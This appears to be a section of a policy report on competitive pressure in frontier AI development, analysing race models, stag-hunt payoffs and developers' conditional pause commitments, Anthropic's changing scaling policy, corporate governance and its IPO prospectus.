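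The same arithmetic shows why the dispute between Amodei and Lifland matters so much. Suppose the risk stays at 50% for nine years of research and drops to 10% in the tenth. With d at 0.75%, a person's chance of reaching a safe future is 50% with no pause, about 49% with a two-year pause and about 83% with a ten-year pause. On those assumptions, a short pause is slightly worse than none, unless people use it to arrange a longer one.

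People also lose less from a delay if existing AI can supply many of the benefits. Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that today's models alone could transform science and medicine. Carlsmith sees promise in narrower or less autonomous systems, but suspects that relying on them would mean giving up more than their supporters hope.

### Power, rivals and backlash

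Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. An ordinary domestic regulator adds little to this danger because it doesn't have to build what it regulates, just as the US aviation authority certifies aircraft without building any. The danger is much greater if countries merge all frontier development into one project, or if one country uses military dominance to impose limits on the rest. Such a plan would do more harm than good if it were more likely to lead to its leaders seizing lasting control than to prevent a catastrophe. But an unrestrained race can also concentrate power, and a slower pace might give governments time to build better checks on that power.

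Slowing down can also help a less careful developer reach AGI first. Suppose a careful developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it reaches AGI first, a careless one has a 40% chance, and the careless one has a 10% chance of being first. The overall risk is 22%. A year's delay cuts the careful developer's risk to 15%. The overall risk then falls to 20% if the delay raises the careless developer's chance of being first to 20%, but rises to 22.5% if the delay raises that chance to 30%. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. Carlsmith adds that an authoritarian state might use safe AI to secure permanent dominance, a risk these figures leave out.

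Finally, a badly timed or badly run slowdown could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. The risk is greater with early restraint, because people notice what they are giving up before they see the threat. If a government stopped AI development over a danger that never appeared, it might struggle to win support for stopping again.

Leaders of rival AI companies supported Amodei's September essay, but the political reaction was hostile at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Yet that same month the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei notes that its later accord with AI companies recommended steps similar to the outside evaluation he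 had proposed. Neither the hotline nor the accord limits how fast companies can advance.

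## Why would competing developers race even when all would prefer to go slower?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange to mean that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

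Part of the pressure to keep going is commercial. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. But developers could race even if they cared nothing about money, as long as each thought its own lead would make the world safer or better run.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

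Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can come from distrust of what the rival would do with so much power, even without hatred.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can expect about s − Δ from overtaking and s(1 − e) from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore keep its place with a safety level of up to

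s = Δ / e

or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a 60% chance of success, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 10%. The closest races are the most dangerous.

Armstrong and his co-authors also work out what happens when teams know less. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when capabilities vary between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
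|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely here, and so does adding teams, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats many others.

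The range of capabilities measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If capabilities vary only between 0 and 1, skimping on safety has more effect on who wins. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the probabilities in the second row then rise to 50%, 67% and 67%. When skill hardly matters, the teams take no precautions.

The most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows anything about anyone's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak, or only just ahead, has a reason to take more risk than usual. Without that knowledge, it can't tell when cutting corners would help most.

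That result depends on the model's assumptions. The teams choose their safety level once, so they can't respond to a rival slowing down by slowing down too. Precautions always reduce speed at the same rate, and one team wins everything. The model also doesn't represent time, so while a team can be more careful than its rivals, the whole field can't take an extra year to learn how to make AI safe, which is the main purpose of pacing.

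### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by rushing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that arguments for racing usually assume this situation, and disputes that assumption. It argues that racing is not in a country's own interest, partly because doing so makes opponents more likely to race too.

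Carlsmith thinks the race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each player does best by copying the other. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they cooperate but only a hare if they hunt alone, so each should go for the stag only if they expect help.

In his example of two countries, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. To turn this into a game, we also need to assign values to the outcomes. For illustration, we can say a good outcome is worth 1 to a developer if it leads, 0.5 if its rival leads and 0.75 if they share the lead, while extinction is worth 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of building superintelligence first.

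If one developer rushes alone, it can expect 50% of 1, or 0.5. If both slow down, each gets 90% of 0.75, or 0.675. The payoffs to one developer are:

| | Rival slows | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Developer rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Developers that would all prefer to go slower are in a stag hunt, where each should slow down if its rival slows down and rush if its rival rushes. If a developer isn't sure what its rival will do, slowing down is better when the chance that the rival slows down is above about 46%.

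Now keep everything else the same but cut the three risks to 5%, 10% and 2%.

| | Rival slows | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 0.735 | 0.45 |
| Developer rushes | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Each developer now does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, yet both would still be slightly better off if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it, because even a developer certain that its rival would slow down would get a payoff of 0.95 by rushing and only 0.735 by slowing down.

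Two chief executives who want the same things can therefore be playing different games because they disagree about the risk. A developer that puts the risk at 50% mainly needs reassurance that its rival will hold back too, while one that puts it at 5% needs a rule with penalties. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) makes the same point with different numbers and adds a third case, in which anyone who builds the AI destroys everything. A developer that believed this would have no reason to build the AI, even if a rival was going to.

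In the first table, rushing is still the best reply to a rival that rushes, because only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that this changes if a second attempt adds risk. If both developers' AIs could cause a catastrophe, and their failures were independent, the risk when both rush would be 80%. Each developer's payoff would fall to 0.15, less than the 0.20 it would get by slowing down while its rival rushed. Slowing down would then be best whatever the rival did.

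### Does a worse catastrophe deter racing?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race that even the threat of a severe catastrophe does not stop. Waiting is normally sensible when a mistake would do great harm, but it loses much of its value if the developer that waits comes second and suffers the same catastrophe anyway.

With Carlsmith's risks, making the catastrophe worse can give a developer more reason to rush or more reason to slow down, depending on what its rival is likely to do. If the rival is certain to rush, the risk is 55% if the developer rushes too and 60% if it doesn't, so a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to rush. But if the rival might slow down, a worse catastrophe can make slowing down more attractive. When extinction is worth 0, the rival must be at least 46% likely to slow down before the developer does better by slowing down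 too. When extinction is worth −1, that threshold falls to about 26%, so the developer needs less trust in its rival but still needs some.

The developers could also make winning matter less by credibly promising to share the benefits. If a good outcome were then worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.7 to the loser, the required chance would fall to about 18%. Armstrong and his co-authors likewise suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects.

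A developer that expects its rival to rush may also have a better option than rushing. Grace gives an example in which the best response to a racing opponent is to put everything into safety, because half of that work also makes the opponent's AI safer. In the first table, a developer would do better to drop out than to race if the safety research it then shared cut its rival's risk from 60% to below 30%. Few companies could count on that, since the research would have to work and the rival would have to use it.

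### More players and mistaken beliefs

Restraint requires more trust when there are more developers. Suppose one developer rushing is enough to undo everyone else's restraint, and the payoffs stay as they were. To choose restraint, a developer with one rival needs to think that rival is at least 46% likely to slow down. With four rivals who decide independently, it needs to think each is at least 82% likely to do so. Companies don't really decide independently, though, and two or three slowing down together might persuade the rest.

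A single developer that sees no danger can also start a race. With the same values, it would expect 0.75 whether both developers slowed or both rushed, and 1 if it rushed alone, so it would gain nothing from an agreement to slow down. A worried rival that knew this would expect 0.35 from rushing and 0.20 from slowing, so it would rush too. Carlsmith considers this worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because at least one side wouldn't want a joint slowdown even if someone could enforce it.

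Developers may also overrate their own safety. In the first table, each developer thinks its own AI carries a 50% risk and its rival's 60%, and they can't both be right. If both accepted that the risk was 55% for each AI, the required chance would drop from 46% to 33%. A developer that put its own risk below 32.5% and its rival's at 60% would rush even if it were certain the rival would slow down.

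Misjudging who is ahead has a similar effect. A developer that thinks it would win nine races out of ten must be 61% confident that its rival will slow, compared with 15% for one that thinks it would win only one in ten. If both are overconfident, they will demand too much reassurance. Underestimating a lead can be dangerous too. In Armstrong's model, at an enmity of 1, a team that is 0.6 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead will accept an 80% chance of disaster instead of 40%.

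Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If a government keeps saying that its opponent is bound to race, the opponent has less reason to expect that government to hold back, and so less reason to hold back itself.

### Watching and responding

Real developers can slow down for a month, see what their rivals do and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising companies that can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a constant speed, g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. There is no danger until the best model goes past what safety allows, but after that a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits at any time.

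In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's profits rise at a rate α with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the chance of disaster per unit of time is a constant, λ, whenever the best AI model is past the safe level. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing all the time with pacing, in which companies with equal capability advance only as fast as safety does.

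| Risk of disaster | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting pacing |
| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

If safety moves at half the top speed, with α = 2 and β = 1, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Below the lower one, the extra profit from faster progress outweighs the danger to the companies, so both prefer racing and neither is trapped in it. Everyone else may be worse off, since the companies count only their own profits. Between the cut-offs, the companies are in another stag hunt, where both would prefer pacing but neither gains by slowing down if its rival never will.

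The gap between the cut-offs is (1 − g)β, so companies can get stuck in a race they both dislike over a wider range of risks when one company's progress hurts the other's profits more.

Within this range, each company can promise to keep to the agreed pace as long as the other does, and to race if the other speeds up. This threat deters cheating only if the cheating would be noticed soon enough. If companies hide their newest models for six months and the agreed pace is half speed, a company that cheats can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think outside evaluators with access to internal models would make pacing easier to sustain.

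This need not contradict Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of information. Teams in Armstrong's model learn exactly how close the race is and can't respond to a rival's restraint, while companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn whether a rival is keeping its side of a bargain. An evaluator might therefore do the most good by confirming that each company is keeping to the agreed pace, without revealing more than necessary about who is ahead.

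An agreement to slow down is also easier to sustain before the best AI system is far past the safe level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, existing systems stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. A leader whose system is already far past the safe level would have to give up growth for a long time while still facing much of the risk, so it keeps racing.

In their earlier paper, a company that stops can never restart, and each company thinks there is some chance that the other is the kind that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible.

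Faster detection doesn't always help in that case. If companies can quickly confirm that a rival has stopped, each is tempted to keep going until it gets that confirmation, so neither stops first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes worthwhile because the rival will see it and follow almost immediately. Developers may therefore need an agreed stopping date as well as a way to check, and both depend on what verification can achieve.

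### How much speed the contest adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of competition. In Gan's example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three instead followed one rule for research spending, chosen to serve their joint interest, the same progress would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

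Even without a race, a company might go too fast because it wants its profits sooner and bears only part of the loss if its work causes a catastrophe. These two reasons can justify giving up a reduction in total hazard of at most 0.0075 per month of delay. But at full speed in this example, each extra month of delay would reduce the hazard by 0.083, roughly what an 8% chance of catastrophe would add. Gan attributes the rest of the gap to the prize for coming first.

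That conclusion follows partly from the model's assumptions. Gan assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, then sets how strongly the contest rewards speed to produce that result. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. When the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no level of that reward leads companies to put half of their computing power into research. The model also leaves out any danger after the takeoff ends. The example is better evidence about which policies change the incentive to race than about how many months they would gain.

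In the model, if one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the race continues. The White House accord, which sets no speed limit, doesn't slow the modeled race.

If companies published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. But Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late, keep some work private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

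Companies also race harder when they have more competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. When the market is large enough, companies in this model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Having fewer companies might therefore make the race safer, though mergers and agreements between competitors can conflict with antitrust law.

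### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders knew that starting another careful company would also add another competitor. Amodei justifies the decision with a theory he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic would develop and publish safety methods that others could use, and its responsible practices would attract good staff, which would push rivals to adopt similar practices. It would also publish detailed risk analyses, which would help the public oversee the industry. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

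Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He describes similar but less regular effects through customers and the media.

Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what matters to recruits. He objects more strongly to the rest of the strategy, arguing that Anthropic draws others into both races by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, and that its safety standards are far too low to make this worthwhile.

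Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the theory works best for the leading company but that leading also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, despite many mistakes. He also says the theory still works, though less well, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place.

Judging by the first payoff table, the trade might be worth making if both developers would rush anyway. Suppose Anthropic's example halved all three of Carlsmith's risks, to 25%, 30% and 5%. Each developer's payoff when both rush would rise from 0.35 to 0.55. But rushing alone would now yield 0.75, more than the 0.71 from slowing together, so the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. If the developers would otherwise have slowed down together and now rushed, each one's payoff would fall from 0.675 to 0.55.

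The theory is therefore strongest if a race was going to happen with or without Anthropic. It is also more convincing for practices that a rival can copy without falling behind, such as publishing risk reports, than for slowing down. A rival that also slowed down would risk its place in the race, and a better reputation among job applicants might not make up for that.

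## What have developers promised, and what binds them?

Since 2018, frontier developers have published promises to hold back. The main ones are OpenAI's Charter, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and companies' own safety frameworks.

| Document | Trigger | Promised action | Way out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to AGI first | Stop competing and help that project | Details left to case-by-case agreements | OpenAI |
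| Seoul commitments (2024) | A company can't keep a model's risk below a threshold | Don't develop or deploy the model | Each company sets its own thresholds | Each company |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (2025) | A model reaches a dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready | Don't train or deploy it | A rival is about to reach the same capability with weaker safeguards | Anthropic |
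| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (2026) | Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, or all its rivals at that level have strong safeguards | Delay development and deployment as needed | The lead disappears, or one rival is careless | Chief executive and a designated safety officer |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | Put safeguards in place before release, or during development if Critical | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
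| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Tighten security, and release only with an adequate safety case | Other companies don't adopt similar measures | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta's framework (2025) | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Stop development | Other tools already make the same harm possible | Senior leadership |
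| xAI's framework (2025) | A model fails set tests, for example by answering too many dangerous requests | Add safeguards before release | Mainly covers release and use, not training | xAI |

In every row, the company itself decides whether the conditions of its promise have been met. The Charter requires the most difficult judgment, because OpenAI would have to conclude that a competitor was both close to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over concerns about safety, so the two companies might disagree about which of them is safety-conscious. The clause also assumes that one project is clearly ahead. When several companies are only a few months apart, each can claim to be as close to AGI as the others.

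OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals is stricter than Rodriguez's summary of it, "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." Before loosening its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, announce the change, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI would make these judgements itself.

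### How Anthropic's pledge changed

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company could keep the risk acceptable.

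The promise had exceptions from the start, and they grew over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The policy's first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor advancing so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

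Many people mistakenly thought the pledge was unconditional. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in 2024, led the policy's rewrite for version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he acknowledges that readers could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and says the company was responsible for that impression.

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that competition had grown.

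Anthropic kept its safeguards, including those meant to keep its models from helping amateurs make biological weapons. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to set safety goals and publicly grade its progress on them. A company can meet goals like these without waiting for rivals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by finishing an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards.

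Anthropic also changed its thresholds. Under the old policy, the company had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. According to its log of changes (Anthropic 2026), the company decided on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that crossing it was becoming increasingly hard to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

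Anthropic revised the definition of that doubling in April and again in July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the threshold doesn't count as crossed if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays steady. A trigger that a company can redefine as its models approach it doesn't bind the company tightly, even though Anthropic published each change with its reasons and the quantity is hard to define.

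Anthropic may now be close to the new threshold, since METR found that the company's progress had nearly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed only if further acceleration also looked likely. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 19 November 2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This is weak evidence that the company has crossed any particular threshold.

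Crossing the threshold wouldn't by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down, though the company would have to get an outside review of any risk report with important redactions. Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that its own is safe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

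The promise to delay therefore doesn't cover a close race against at least one careless rival, which is the most dangerous kind of race in Armstrong's model and the kind American companies are usually in. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it goes ahead partly on the grounds that rivals are imposing similar risks anyway, its board and the trust that helps govern the company must approve the risk report.

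### "We will slow if others do"

Anthropic defends conditional promises by arguing that the risk to society depends on every developer. It says that if one company pauses and the rest continue, the least careful companies determine how fast AI advances, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. The payoffs in Carlsmith's stag hunt support this argument when a rival is certain to rush.

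Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with version 3.0 but came to prefer it to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the pledge, they reasoned, it would either have honoured it and fallen behind or used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund felt the loss of the pledge less than others did because they had never thought the company was likely to pause.

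They still see a drawback, because a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. Anthropic won't achieve the same effect by calling the risk unacceptable and defending a release in the same report. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may feel free to weaken theirs.

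A more basic criticism is that the condition may never be met. Suppose Anthropic had five rivals with highly capable models, and each independently had an 80% chance of meeting Anthropic's safety standard. The chance that all five would meet it is only about 33%. If every company promises to slow down once the others do, they can all keep racing without breaking a promise. Each company needs to know which rivals count, what they must do, by what date, and who will check. None of the frameworks in the table specifies all of this.

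On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, the Anthropic Institute. They argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development, or halt it for a while, Quartz (2026) reported. They worried that AI could improve itself faster than society can manage the consequences, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. All the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed.

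The post didn't commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the post was a genuine call to slow down.

Others found the timing suspicious. Anthropic (2026) had announced three days earlier that it had confidentially filed to go public, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out how close together the two events were. But the timing can't show what Anthropic intended, because a company that releases models and raises money as often as Anthropic does will make most of its safety statements near a release or a funding round.

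Amodei's own position has changed too. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". His reasons were that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple and that authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in democratic countries stopped. In September he urged the industry and democratic governments to slow down together, and to seek cooperation with China while keeping export controls on chips.

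In an essay between the two, Amodei said safety advocates had until then mostly limited their requests to measures that would keep options open, because few policymakers saw a need to act before AI's radical effects appeared. He still opposes a pause, but he seems to have changed his mind about whether democracies can slow down at all without handing their lead to China.

In November he went beyond the conditional promise with Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, which applies whatever its rivals do. Reuters points out that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends for everyone. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic will wait if others are bound too.

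On the same day, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment, according to Tech Trenches. On its face, this new promise doesn't depend on what rivals do. But OpenAI gave no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement, so nobody outside the company could tell when it had to stop.

### Boards and trusts

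In principle, a company's board could make it keep its promises, but this can be hard. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. That dispute wasn't about a pause, but a board that wanted one would face the same staff and investors.

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business, and a safety committee on the foundation's board can block a release. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would put its mission ahead of shareholders' interests when deciding safety questions, which gives the directors legal cover to slow down. However, the foundation began with about a quarter of the company's shares, so it would lose a lot of money if a slowdown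 reduced their value.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, that the trust has less power than this suggests. The founders together hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company issues. With employees' support, the founders can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

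In April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust could use such a review to expose a broken promise, but the company's Responsible Scaling Policy gives it no general power to stop a training run. Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

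Amodei and his co-founders have enough control over Anthropic that outside investors couldn't outvote them if they wanted to stop training for a year. Those investors also couldn't make them keep a promise to stop, so Anthropic's restraint depends heavily on what a few people believe.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This makes a costly delay easier to defend in court. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike that balance, so a member of the public who thought Anthropic was moving too fast could not.

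### Staff, customers and the law

Employees know more than outsiders about what a company is doing, and they are hard to replace. Anthropic promises to share complete risk reports with at least 200 of its employees, and to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promises that its contracts won't stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Many employees of frontier developers signed the summer's open letter on pacing and would probably support a slowdown. But many own shares, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to restore a chief executive the board had fired.

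Customers put less pressure on developers to slow down than to fix faults in their products. A bank might drop a model that leaked its data or attacked another company's computers, which gives developers a strong reason to fix such faults. But the bank has little reason to care how fast a developer is training its next model, and it might leave if a rival's model were better. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

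The threat of lawsuits similarly encourages a company to avoid harms that a court could trace to it and that it could afford to pay for. It adds little extra deterrent against larger harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a disaster would bankrupt Anthropic, one ten times worse wouldn't increase the company's own loss.

State laws come closest to making voluntary frameworks binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue rate of $16.8 billion, so the fine matters less than the accompanying publicity and legal finding. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

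The framework that a state enforces may not contain the company's strongest promises. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, says this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. If he is right, Anthropic could change how it uses a new model in research without breaking a promise that California can enforce.

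Companies also help decide what the law will require. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026. Tech Trenches reports that the bill would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation, though Anthropic said it would revise that part. Six weeks later, Amodei called for a much stronger law.

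Amodei answered Calvin's criticism with a list of choices that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including supporting SB 53, holding back Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and filtering out biological information so aggressively that some legitimate users suffered. Mowshowitz accepts that the losses were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced several of the choices. The list is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for safety. But most of the choices lost Anthropic customers or goodwill without slowing its research, so they are weaker evidence about whether it would give up its place in the race.

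### What the prospectus shows

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. A prospectus is unusually useful evidence about a company's incentives, because investors can sue if it misleads them. But lawyers list almost every risk they can think of, so a warning that safety could reduce revenue doesn't prove that Anthropic will neglect safety. The prospectus's account of how Anthropic plans to make money is better evidence of its incentives.

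According to Mowshowitz, that plan centres on "closing the loop", or using Anthropic's models to develop better ones. The company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. Each model that researchers use internally should help them finish the next one sooner, and the next one should bring in more customers. A long waiting period would therefore slow the process that Anthropic says its business depends on. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from admitting embedded evaluators.

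New models bring in much of Anthropic's revenue. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which describes an earlier draft of the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic believes it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete. Safety research needs the same chips, money and skilled people as work on new models. In a sample week in July, 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety. In the final prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

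Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). By September, a typical group of customers was spending about nine times as much as it had a year before. A company growing this fast loses far more revenue by delaying a product for six months than it would have a year earlier.

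Anthropic has also promised to pay for computing power years in advance. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, puts its cloud agreements at about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at about $67 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, these agreements alone would take between two-thirds and nearly all of it.

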